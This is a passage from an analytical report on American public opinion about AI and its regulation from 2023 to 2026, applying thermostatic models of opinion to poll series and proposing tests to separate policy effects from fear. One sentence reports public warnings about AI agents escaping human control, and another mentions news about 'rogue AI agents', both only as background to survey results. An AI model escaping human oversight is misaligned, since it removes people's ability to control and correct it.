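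Those trends are mixed. YouGov found that distrust of AI's accuracy rose from 43% in March 2025 to 50% later that year, but the share of workers worried about losing jobs or hours to AI had stayed at 34% or 35% since July 2023. The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a new increase in concern in September 2026, while Quinnipiac's poll that month found expectations of harm about the same as in March.

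Pew's series also has a small flaw. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. The answer options were the same, and Pew treats the results as one trend. The 2021 figure affects the total increase but not the long plateau since 2023.

### Is AI moving too fast?

Questions about the pace of AI development come closer to measuring a relative preference than questions about concern or harm do. Four national polls asked about pace in 2026. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) cites the first, by Fox News. The 71% figure from May mentioned earlier comes from YouGov (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC.

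| Poll | Month in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those giving one of the three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Pew | February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov | May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| AP-NORC | September | 64% | 25% | 8% | 66% |

Among people with an opinion, the share who say AI is moving too fast shows no trend from January to May, and the highest figure is Pew's, from February. The raw figures rise over those months, but they are not directly comparable, because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% of people chose it, whereas YouGov's three answers account for everyone. Neither Pew nor AP-NORC reports an earlier result for its own question, so it is impossible to say whether more Americans think AI is moving too fast than in 2023.

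The majority is larger when polls ask what companies should do. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% is 13 points higher than the share who told AP-NORC that month that AI was developing too quickly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

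Even a long series of polls on AI's pace would test something slightly different from a reaction to deployment. If AI advanced at a constant speed for five years and people always wanted it to go half as fast, the share answering "too fast" should stay flat even as the amount of AI in use grew enormously. That share should rise only if AI accelerated or people wanted it to go more slowly. AI may have accelerated, or at least surprised people. In March 2026 a slight majority told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

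### Users and non-users

People who use AI think better of it. YouGov (2026) asked Americans in March what effects they expect AI to have on society:

| Experience of AI | Share of adults | Expect positive effects | Expect negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it regularly | 22% | 39% | 26% |
| Have used it, but not regularly | 43% | 14% | 51% |
| Have only seen others use it | 17% | 4% | 62% |
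| Neither | 14% | 2% | 60% |

These differences could arise because using AI makes people like it, or because people who like AI are more likely to use it. In the first case, the spread of AI would gradually make the public more favorable to it.

Suppose that 40 people in a town of 100 like AI, 60 dislike it, and nobody ever changes their mind. At first, only 20 people use AI, and all of them like it, compared with 25% of non-users (20 out of 80). Later, use spreads to 50 people, including 35 who like AI and 15 who dislike it but have to use it at work. Now 70% of users like AI, as do 10% of non-users (5 out of 50). Users are much more likely than non-users to like AI both times, but the share who like it falls in both groups even though nobody's opinion has changed.

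There is good evidence that attitudes affect who uses AI. When Pew asked people who don't use chatbots why, 54% named concern about their personal information as a major reason, and 45% named distrust of the answers. Only 20% thought they were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months.

The national trend also cannot show whether using AI makes people less negative about it, because even a real effect could be too small to see. In YouGov's figures, about 42% of people who have used AI expect negative effects, against 61% of those who have not, a gap of 19 points. If using AI caused the whole gap, the 16-point increase in chatbot use that Pew found would have reduced national negativity by only about 3 points (0.16 × 19), and one month of bad news could offset that.

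### Following the same people

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years fell by 1.4 points (confidence interval −5.1 to +2.3), which is not a clear change. Over the same period, their opposition to data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points, so people can turn against a particular kind of deployment without becoming more pessimistic about AI as a whole.

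Annenberg also split the respondents in each wave by how often they had used AI in the past month. The table gives the percentage expecting a positive impact minus the percentage expecting a negative one.

| Use in the past month | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −35 | −45 |
| Once, twice or a few times | −32 | −26 |
| Many times or almost every day | −11 | 0 |
| All adults | −25 | −21 |

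The gap between heavy users and non-users almost doubled, from 24 points to 45, while overall opinion hardly changed. Heavy users may have warmed to AI as non-users cooled, but the makeup of the groups may also have shifted, because Annenberg regrouped people by use in each survey. Reported daily use fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used AI at all rose from 16% to 21%. If the people who cut back were less enthusiastic, the remaining heavy users would look more enthusiastic and the non-users more hostile, as in the imaginary town.

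The fall in use is surprising because Pew found chatbot use at a record high in February. People may misremember their use, since the correlation between their answers in the two waves was only 0.66. Four months is also a short time for AI's spread to change people's views of it.

Annenberg's published figures do not show how opinion changed among people who started using AI between the waves, compared with people who never did. That comparison would be much more informative. Pew and Gallup could make it over a longer period, because both survey standing panels whose members may have answered the same questions several years apart. It would still not be conclusive, because people may have begun warming to AI before they started using it. An experiment that gave a chatbot to randomly chosen people and later compared their views with everyone else's would avoid this problem.

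### A question that would test the theory

None of the repeated questions is about whether people want more AI or less. Pollsters could model one on the Swedish study of private welfare services and ask, "Compared with today, would you like to see AI used more, less or about the same amount?" They would need to ask separately about workplaces, schools, medicine and government offices.

The question's wording and answer options, including any "not sure", would have to stay the same every year, and the sample would have to be random. The survey should also record how much AI people use and how much they think others use. If use rose from half of adults to nearly all of them while the share wanting less AI stayed flat, anyone defending the theory would need independent evidence that Americans had come to want more AI over that period.

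## Has American demand for AI regulation moved against policy?

No pollster has regularly asked Americans whether they want more AI, but several have asked more than once whether they want more regulation of it. So far the answers have not followed the thermostatic pattern. Demand for regulation rose most between early 2023 and late 2024, when the federal government was adding rules, and barely changed over the following year, when it removed them. Demand rose again in 2026, but by then policy was moving in both directions and more people expected AI to destroy jobs.

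### What government did

American AI policy was tightening until January 2025. In October 2023, President Biden signed a broad executive order that made companies report safety tests of their most powerful AI models to the government. Governments were competing to lead the world in AI standards at the time, according to AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025). In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, which was meant to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, though the state later postponed its start.

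In 2025, federal AI rules loosened while some states tightened theirs. President Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office. Republicans in Congress then tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the moratorium, which left state laws as they were. California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). In September 2025 it adopted a law that, from January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York adopted a similar law in December.

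Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is harder to classify. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticised major news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked the laws. Readers who believed those reports would have thought the policy level (P) had fallen much further than it had.

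Federal policy moved both ways in 2026:

- In the spring, the White House published a legislative framework that still called for preemption but left policing, zoning and procurement to the states. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, saw this as a concession to the backlash against AI.
- In early June, Trump signed an order that Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats as a change of course. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. The process is voluntary, as Williams (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order*, explains.
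- Days later, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

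Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by October, when Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over Colorado's law. Preemption was still in dispute at the end of November, by which time the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the previous December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). After the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard and tougher oversight were now possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

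Wlezien could use the defence budget as a single yearly measure of policy, but nobody can reduce AI policy to one number a year. National polls also average the reactions of people who experienced different policy changes. In 2025, Californians gained a major state AI law and lost a federal order, while people in states without AI laws only lost the federal order.

### The longest series

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans whether many industries should be more regulated, less regulated or neither. In February 2023, 57% wanted more regulation of AI. By September 2024 the figure had risen by 15 points (YouGov, 2024), while views on most other industries had hardly changed.

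The other industries serve as a comparison group, because a general change in mood about regulation should affect them too. The table compares AI with the average for pharmaceuticals, health insurance, health care, social media, pornography, tobacco, oil and gas, and news media. It draws on the two reports and on two sets of detailed results, YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2024) and *Industry regulation* (2025).

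| Percentage wanting more regulation | Feb 2023 | Sept 2024 | Aug 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 57 | 72 | 71 |
| Average of the eight other industries | 54 | 56 | 58 |
| Difference | 3 | 16 | 13 |

Between the first two surveys, in February 2023 and September 2024, demand for additional regulation rose sharply for AI and only slightly for the other industries, even though Biden's order came in between. If nothing else had changed, a thermostatic public would have wanted less additional regulation after the order. The preferred level (P*) must therefore have risen by more than any thermostatic response reduced demand. Rising worry is the obvious candidate, since concern in Pew's yearly series jumped at about the same time.

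But the two readings were nineteen months apart, so demand could have climbed to 78% by October 2023 and then slipped to 72% in response to Biden's order. To find out, YouGov would have needed to ask the question just before he signed the order.

The second interval is a better test because federal policy loosened while Pew's measure of concern stayed flat. Under the thermostatic model, demand for AI regulation should have risen. It did not, while average demand for regulating the other eight industries rose by about 2 points.

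Still, the test is weak. YouGov asks only about half its sample about each industry, and 512 people answered the question about AI in August 2025. Allowing for sampling error in both surveys, the true change since September 2024 could have been anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. State laws were also moving in the opposite direction from federal policy.

The share of people wanting more regulation also had little room to rise. People who already wanted more in 2024 may have wanted it more urgently after Trump repealed Biden's order, but that would not change the share. Some of that extra demand should show up in the share who wanted AI to be "much more" regulated, but that rose only from 49% to 50%.

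Measured demand was a little higher by spring 2026. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), 75% wanted AI to be more regulated and 4% wanted it to be less regulated, for net support of +71, compared with +67 in September 2024 and +64 in August 2025. But people in the 2026 survey answered this question after six others about their feelings towards AI, its effects and whether they trusted it, while in the earlier surveys AI was one item in a list that also included dairy and trucking. Thinking about the dangers of AI first may have made some people keener on regulation, so the increase is not reliable evidence of change.

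### An apparent fall in Pew's polls

Pew's figures look most like a thermostatic response. Governing (2023) reports that 67% of respondents in a 2023 Pew survey worried that government regulation of generative AI would not go far enough. The comparable figure for AI in 2024 was 58%, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*. Biden's order came between the two surveys, so it may have satisfied some of the demand.

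The two groups were not comparable, however. In 2023, Pew asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only asked people who had already heard of them. In 2024, it asked the whole sample about AI in general.

People also had an easier way to avoid taking sides in 2024. In 2023, a quarter of Democrats and 39% of Republicans thought regulation would go too far, which implies that roughly a third of all respondents did. Together with the 67%, that accounts for nearly everybody. In 2024, only 21% said "too far", and another 21% chose neither side.

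The fall disappears when undecided respondents are left out. Among those who took a side, the share more worried about too little regulation was about 68% in 2023 (67 out of roughly 99) and 73% in 2024 (58 out of 79). This is not good evidence of a rise either, because the subject and sample changed between the two years.

The question also measures relative preference imperfectly. RealClearPolling describes the 58% as believing that government had "not gone far enough", but Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* presents the result as a comparison between concern about too little regulation and concern about too much. Someone satisfied with today's rules can still worry that government will fail to keep up.

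### More recent readings

Three other pollsters have repeated a question about regulation since Trump returned to office.

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (Feb–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
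| Navigator | Want more regulation of AI | 60% (Dec 2025) | 66% (Oct 2026) |

All three rose, but only slightly. The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults in March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Fewer people declined to answer than in 2025, and among those who gave an opinion, the share saying that government is not doing enough rose 3 points, from 82% to 85%. Quinnipiac also doesn't offer "too much" as an answer, so someone who wants the existing rules repealed has to say that government is doing "enough".

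An answer of "not enough" may also reflect distrust of the people in charge. In the Fox News poll that RealClearPolling cites, 63% of voters doubted that the federal government could properly regulate AI. Democrats have become more sceptical about this than Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). People who lose faith in the government's competence may start to say that it isn't doing enough, even if the rules and the number of rules they want stay the same.

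The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys are more useful for studying change, because 93% of the people in the first wave took part in the second. Across everyone interviewed, the share answering "too little" rose by 2.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, it rose by 3.4 points (−0.3 to +7.1), which narrowly misses statistical significance. The share answering "about the right amount" dropped from 26% to 22%, and "too much" stayed at 8%.

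Annenberg began its second wave about two weeks after Trump's June order on testing new models. If people had noticed the order and thought of it as regulation, demand for more should have fallen slightly, but the estimate rose. This is weak evidence against the theory, since a voluntary scheme adds little to policy and many people had probably not heard of it.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the largest increase. In October 2026, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, for net support of +54. Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation.

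Navigator supplies polling to progressive campaigners and politicians, and it usually surveys about 1,000 registered voters through opt-in online panels. Chance alone could produce a change of about 4 points between two samples of that size, so a rise of 6 points is probably real. Navigator's political purpose matters less for the trend than for the level if the wording and panels stayed the same.

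Measured support for more AI regulation varies widely between pollsters. In a June 2026 poll of 2,585 registered voters for The Center Square, a news service run by a free-market foundation, 45% said there was too little regulation of AI and 13% said too much, for net support of +32 (Columbia Gorge News, 2026). Annenberg's figure a few weeks later was +60. Joining the two polls into one series would falsely show a huge surge in demand.

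One-off polls confirm that demand is high, but they don't show whether it is changing. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, nearly eight in ten voters said AI regulation was extremely or very urgent for the federal government (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In a Quinnipiac University poll that September, 86% of respondents said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

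### Opinion on preemption

YouGov has also asked twice about a policy that Trump was pursuing, in which the federal government would block states from passing their own AI laws. It first asked 14,928 adults, two weeks before the December 2025 order. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025) lists the percentages without labels, but if they run in the usual order, from strong support to strong opposition, 34% were in favour, 36% were against and 30% were unsure. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 31% were in favour, 40% were against and 30% were unsure.

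This shift is in the thermostatic direction, because people became less willing to loosen the rules after the president tried to loosen them. But it is small compared with the sampling error in the second survey, which had only 1,099 respondents. Voters who dislike Trump may also have turned against loosening the rules because he supported it.

Support for preemption is a poor guide to relative preference. In the spring survey, 31% supported blocking state laws but only 4% wanted AI to be less regulated. So at least 27% of adults supported preemption without wanting less regulation, and some of them probably wanted one strict national law. Annenberg found in its first wave that 52% of Americans thought the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, while only 15% preferred the states. Those who preferred federal leadership could see a federal ban on state laws as the first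 step towards proper regulation.

### Policy or fear?

None of these increases can show whether demand has moved against policy. If relative preference (R) rises by 6 points on some scale of regulation, government may have cut regulation by 6 points while the public's preferred level stayed the same, or the preferred level may have risen by 6 points while the law stayed the same. Regulation may also have risen by 4 points while the preferred level rose by 10. Social scientists call this an identification problem, because several causes would produce the same data and the data cannot show which one occurred.

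The solution is to measure changes in the preferred level separately, as Wlezien did using Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union. For AI, the closest equivalent is fear of what AI will do.

Fear that AI will reduce jobs has grown. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026). In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share of workers at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

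YouGov's polls show no such rise over the winter. YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans in February 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which was not significantly different from September 2025. The figure was 64% in the spring. YouGov and Quinnipiac could both be right if most of the increase came between April and September 2025. In that case, growing fear about jobs would not easily explain an increase in demand for regulation that began in December.

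Fear for human survival is more likely to have affected the later polls. In September 2026, after public warnings about AI agents escaping human control, 73% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. About two-thirds of respondents in another poll that month saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Neither poll gives an earlier result for the same question, so they don't show whether the fear has grown.

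Navigator's polls suggest that AI became a higher priority for Americans around then. The share who put it among the top five priorities for the president and Congress was 7% in December 2025 and 11% in August 2026, then rose to 16% in September and 21% in October. The warnings explain this near-doubling since August better than anything the government did in those two months. They may also explain part of the 6-point rise in demand for regulation, although Navigator reports no results for that question between December and October.

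The next table sets the changes in policy, demand and worry side by side.

| Period | Policy | Demand for regulation | Worry about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 – Sept 2024 | Tightened | Up 15 points (YouGov) | Up sharply in 2023, then flat (Pew) |
| Sept 2024 – Aug 2025 | Loosened in Washington, tightened in some states | Down 1 point (YouGov) | Flat (Pew) |
| April 2025 – March 2026 | Both ways | Up 5 points (Quinnipiac) | Expectation of job losses up 14 points (Quinnipiac) |
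| Dec 2025 – Oct 2026 | Both ways | Up 6 points (Navigator) | Widespread fear for survival by September, trend unknown (Quinnipiac) |
| Feb – July 2026 | Both ways | Up 2.5 points, within sampling error (Annenberg) | Expectation of harm to the country flat (Annenberg) |

American demand for AI regulation rose clearly when worry about AI rose and changed little when worry was flat. It did not fall when policy tightened or rise when federal policy loosened. These comparisons suggest that worry explains demand better than policy does, but there are only five of them, they overlap in time, and they use different questions.

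The effect of fear could also mask a thermostatic response. In Van Hauwaert and colleagues' analysis of social spending, the response appeared only after they controlled for GDP. A researcher could similarly control for fear of AI and test whether demand for regulation was lower than fear alone would predict when policy was strict, but four YouGov readings in three years are far too few.

Even with more data, controlling for fear would be risky. Some people may become more afraid of AI because government has stopped supervising it. Their fear would then be part of the response to policy, and controlling for it would hide some of that response. Expectations about jobs are a safer control than fear for human survival, because Biden's order did little to protect employment and its repeal gave people little reason to expect more layoffs.

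Politicians also respond to the public, which makes it harder to measure how policy affects demand. If City Journal is right that the White House softened its position on preemption because of the backlash, rising demand made policy less permissive. High demand and stricter policy would then appear together, even if each new rule slightly reduced demand afterwards. Separating the two effects requires polls that ask the same question shortly before and after a decision, and most decisions on AI have no such polls.

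### Tests that could separate them

The best way to test whether demand responds to policy is to compare states, because they have adopted different rules at different times. News about rogue AI agents or layoffs reaches the whole country, whereas a New York law is mainly news in New York. A researcher could measure demand for regulation in New York before and after the law and subtract the change in states that passed no such law.

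Suppose demand for regulation falls from 72% to 70% in New York after the law, while frightening news raises it from 72% to 77% elsewhere. Demand in New York fell by only 2 percentage points, but without the law it would probably have risen by 5, as it did elsewhere. The estimated effect of the law is therefore a fall of 7 points.

This comparison works only if opinion in New York would otherwise have changed as it did in the rest of the country. States may pass AI laws because their residents are already becoming more worried, so the researcher should check that opinion was following similar trends before the law. California provides another comparison. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and a year later he signed a milder one. If opinion is thermostatic, demand in California should have fallen relative to other states after he signed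 the second bill but not after he vetoed the first.

Companies may follow California's rules in every state, which would reduce the contrast between California and other states. People elsewhere who hear about the law might also feel that somebody is dealing with the problem. Both effects would make the thermostatic response look smaller than it is.

Ordinary polls are too small for this test. A national sample of 1,100 includes about 130 Californians, which gives a margin of error of around 8 points for the state. But YouGov's November 2025 survey on preemption was large enough to include roughly 1,700 Californians. Two surveys of that size, one before a law and one after, could usually detect a difference of about 5 points between California and the other states, though weighting would raise that threshold somewhat.

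Researchers could also compare different uses of AI within one state. If a new law covers chatbots for children but not software that screens job applicants, a thermostatic public should become less eager for more rules on chatbots but remain as eager for rules on hiring. General alarm about AI would raise demand for both. The comparison calls for caution because Wlezien's work on social spending found that Americans often responded to total spending without distinguishing between programmes. People might likewise hear that the state had "regulated AI" and want less regulation of every use.

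An experiment would separate the effect of policy from the effect of fear more cleanly. An American version of Bendz and Oskarson's Swedish study could randomly assign people to three groups, telling the first about state laws on AI, the second that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the third nothing. Under the thermostatic model, the first group should want less additional regulation than the third, and the second should want more. Because assignment is random, news about AI would affect all three groups equally.

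The researchers should first ask people how much regulation they think exists, which the Swedish study did not do. Somebody who already knows about California's law has no reason to change their answer after reading about it. Reading about a law on catastrophic accidents could also frighten people, because it tells them that legislators think such accidents are possible. That might raise the level of regulation they prefer, while the law itself lowers their demand for more. To measure this effect and subtract it, the researchers could have a fourth group read about the dangers but not about any law.

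Nobody appears to have run any of these tests on AI regulation. The closest is a summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025). Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for federal AI rules that Congress was considering. This suggests that people still want regulation after hearing an argument against it. But the survey covered rules that government might adopt, whereas a thermostatic response depends on what people believe government has already done.

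## How people learn which way AI policy is moving

People can react only to policy changes they notice, and very few Americans read statutes or executive orders. Political scientists have proposed that people might instead learn from the news whether government is doing more or less, or guess it from the president's party. Both are harder for AI than for defence or welfare, because journalists write a great deal about AI that has nothing to do with rules, and the parties' positions on it have been unclear.

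### News coverage as a signal

Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2019), in *Mass Media as a Source of Public Responsiveness*, tested the first explanation on American defence spending. They collected 602,168 articles on defence from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1980 to 2015. They then used a computer to find sentences containing both a word about spending and a word such as "more" or "less", and about 99,000 articles had at least one. For each fiscal year, they subtracted the downward mentions from the upward ones to estimate what a regular reader would have learned.

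This signal pointed the wrong way in only 7 of 36 years. Its correlation with the change in defence appropriations was 0.56, so readers could also get a rough idea of how large the change was. To check that ordinary people notice such cues, the researchers recruited about 1,350 people online and had each of them read two of the articles. Their impressions of whether spending was going up or down generally matched the computer's count.

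The next test was whether the coverage affected what the public believed. Between 1980 and 1992, the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked people what they wanted the government to do about defence spending and what they thought it was doing. Pollsters rarely ask the second question. People were more likely to think spending was rising when several years of coverage had pointed to increases. The effect was strong among those who often read a newspaper or watched the television news, and undetectable among those who rarely did.

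People who thought military spending was rising tended to want a smaller increase. On seven-point scales, each extra point of perceived growth was associated with a preference about 0.19 points lower. Neuner and colleagues acknowledge that part of this link may come from preferences affecting perceptions, because someone who wants a smaller army may be quicker to believe that the budget is growing.

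The final analysis, for 1981 to 2015, matters most for AI. The researchers split the coverage into the part that spending could account for and the rest. Support for more defence spending fell as the first part accumulated, which is the thermostatic response. It rose as the second part accumulated, probably because that part reflected threats to national security. Reading the same newspapers could therefore both lower and raise people's support for more defence spending.

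AI coverage probably contains much more of the second kind. A report on a new safety law usually describes the dangers legislators had in mind. It may therefore lower demand for further rules by showing that government has acted, but also raise it by alarming the reader. If the alarm has the larger effect, demand will rise after a law passes, even though the public is responding thermostatically to the law itself.

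Neuner and colleagues expected a weaker signal in fields that get less attention and where government mostly acts through regulation, and their later work gives this some support. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien describe a larger study of 17 newspapers and six television channels. Coverage followed spending and influenced opinion on defence, welfare and health, but not on education or the environment. Soroka said that every outlet tracked environmental spending fairly badly. The environment is the most like AI of the five fields, because so much environmental policy consists of rules.

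The same count could go wrong for AI, because there is no budget to check it against. A headline saying that Trump had blocked state AI laws would count as a loosening, even though the laws remained in force. Commentators also tend to assume that the public has followed events. The Next Web, reporting on a 2026 Pew survey, suggested that Americans had noticed Washington's failure to produce a coherent framework for AI, including an abandoned executive order. But Pew had asked about their confidence in government, which could be low for many other reasons. Pollsters could find out what people have noticed by adapting the old defence question to ask whether they think government is now regulating AI more or less than before.

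### Judging by the president's party

Atkinson and colleagues doubt that most people follow policy even through the news. In their account, a voter needs to know only that Democrats generally want government to do more than Republicans do, and which party holds the White House. The voter can then infer that regulation and social spending are probably rising under a Democrat and falling under a Republican. Atkinson and colleagues call this the implied thermostat.

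Their example is President Obama's health reform. Its central feature came from a conservative think tank, and Mitt Romney, a Republican, had proposed a similar plan in Massachusetts. The public still saw the reform as decidedly liberal because a Democratic president championed it and Democrats in Congress passed it.

This kind of inference can produce large swings without anybody changing their mind. *Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier working paper by the same four researchers (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues), gives an example with hypothetical voters spread along a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right. Democratic governments are at 30 and Republican ones at 70. A third of voters are to the left of 30, a third are to the right of 70, and the rest are in between. Whoever is president, the left-hand third wants government to do more and the right-hand third doesn't. The middle third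 wants it to do more only under a Republican, so the share wanting more rises from 33% under a Democrat to 67% under a Republican.

People can use both sources of information at once. Van Hauwaert and colleagues' study of social spending found that the president's party had an effect separate from that of spending. This effect was reliable for the environment, health and welfare, but not for education, which Coggins and colleagues class as an issue on which the parties only occasionally disagree. In 1995, Wlezien found no effect of the president's party, so Americans may have come to rely on it more since then.

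Van Hauwaert and colleagues add that people may partly be responding to laws and executive actions that budget figures miss. That possibility would be very difficult to rule out for AI, because the party in power and the policy change together. Executive orders have been the main instrument of federal AI policy, and a new president can repeal them on the first day in office.

Recent evidence for the implied thermostat is mixed. Good Authority's *On trade, public opinion is already moving away from Trump* (2025) cites a Gallup poll from early February 2025, only weeks after the inauguration and before most of the new tariffs took effect, so Americans could hardly have been reacting to the policy's results. On taxes and spending, however, Good Authority describes an unusually liberal public mood after Biden's presidency, where the theory would predict a conservative one.

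### Three types of issue

Atkinson and colleagues apply the implied thermostat only to issues on which the parties regularly take opposing sides. They sort issues into three types, and opinion on AI would develop differently depending on which type AI belongs to.

| Type of issue | Examples | How opinion moves | What demand for AI rules would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | Taxes, health, regulation of business | Away from the president's party, then back when the other party wins | Fall under Democrats, rise under Republicans |
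| Nonpartisan | Space exploration, national parks, Social Security | Stays level or drifts, whoever is president | Show no link with the president's party |
| Cultural shift | Equality for racial minorities, women and gay people | One way for decades, as people change their minds and generations replace each other | Keep moving in one direction through changes of president |

Coggins and colleagues built decades-long measures of opinion and calculated how far each one moved, in an average year, towards or away from the president's party. Opinion moved away on 20 of the 21 partisan issues, and about half of those results were statistically reliable. It moved away on only 4 of the 10 nonpartisan issues, none of them reliably, and showed no clear reaction on any of the three equality issues. The researchers sorted the issues into these types partly by their own judgement, and they present the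 results more as an illustration of a pattern than as a formal test.

AI resembles two of the listed subjects. Opinion on regulating business moved away from the president's party by an average of 0.41 points a year. Opinion on science and technology moved towards it by 1.5 points a year, though that result is only marginally reliable. Which pattern opinion on AI follows may depend on whether voters come to see AI as an industry that needs supervision or as a scientific enterprise.

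Even if opinion on AI regulation behaves like opinion on business regulation, the effect would be only about 1.6 points over a four-year term, too small for any poll on AI regulation so far to have detected. YouGov's figures did not rise during the first months of Trump's second term, but only about 500 people answered the question, so this is little evidence against an implied thermostat.

### Where AI fits

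So far, AI has looked most like a nonpartisan issue. Trump's administration has mostly opposed AI rules, but his party has not been united behind him. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Republican populists were increasingly at odds with the party's Silicon Valley supporters, and that Senate Republicans had opened an investigation into major AI companies over child safety. A voter who knew only that a Republican was president could easily have misjudged what Congress would do. *Poll*, a report for NBC News (Smith, 2026), found that in March 2026 voters did not trust either party to handle AI.

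Demand for AI rules has also not changed with the president's party as it would on a partisan issue. In YouGov's polls it rose by 15 points between early 2023 and late 2024, under Biden, when it should have fallen. Growing fear of AI could have offset a small fall, but the rise is what one would expect if most people did not know which party wanted stricter rules.

A cultural shift is harder to assess with only five years of data. Unlike support for equality, worry about AI did not begin with the young. In Pew's series, adults under 30 were the least concerned age group in every year from 2021 to 2025, so younger people replacing older ones cannot have caused the jump in concern in 2023. Concern among the young has grown rapidly since then, which could be the start of a generational difference if it lasts as they get older.

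Issues can also change type. Trade unions divided the parties sharply in the 1940s and 1950s but much less in later decades. Coggins and colleagues found almost no reaction to the president's party over the whole period. On AI, the parties may be moving further apart. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in the 2024 Axios Harris Poll, which ranks companies by reputation. By 2026, Democrats had hardly any favourable views of them.

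### Thermostat or partisan sorting?

Answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement show the same separation over a longer period. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* gives the figures to 2025, and Roser gives those for 2026.

| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
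| Republicans | – | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |

Pew reports that Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in 2021. With Democrats at 31% and the whole country at 37%, Republicans must have been in the 40s. Concern therefore rose in both parties between 2021 and 2023. From 2023 to 2026 it rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans. Because the parties are about the same size, the national figure was the same in 2026 as in 2023.

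In the classic thermostatic pattern, supporters of both parties shift their opinions in the same direction, though they may want very different amounts of a policy. Wlezien told the Niskanen Center that Democrats and Republicans respond to spending in virtually identical ways. The Democracy Fund found that supporters of both parties also moved right on immigration under Biden, with Republicans moving further.

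Under partisan sorting, people adopt their party's position or judge an issue by whether their side is in charge. The parties move apart, and the national average can stay the same even when many people change their minds.

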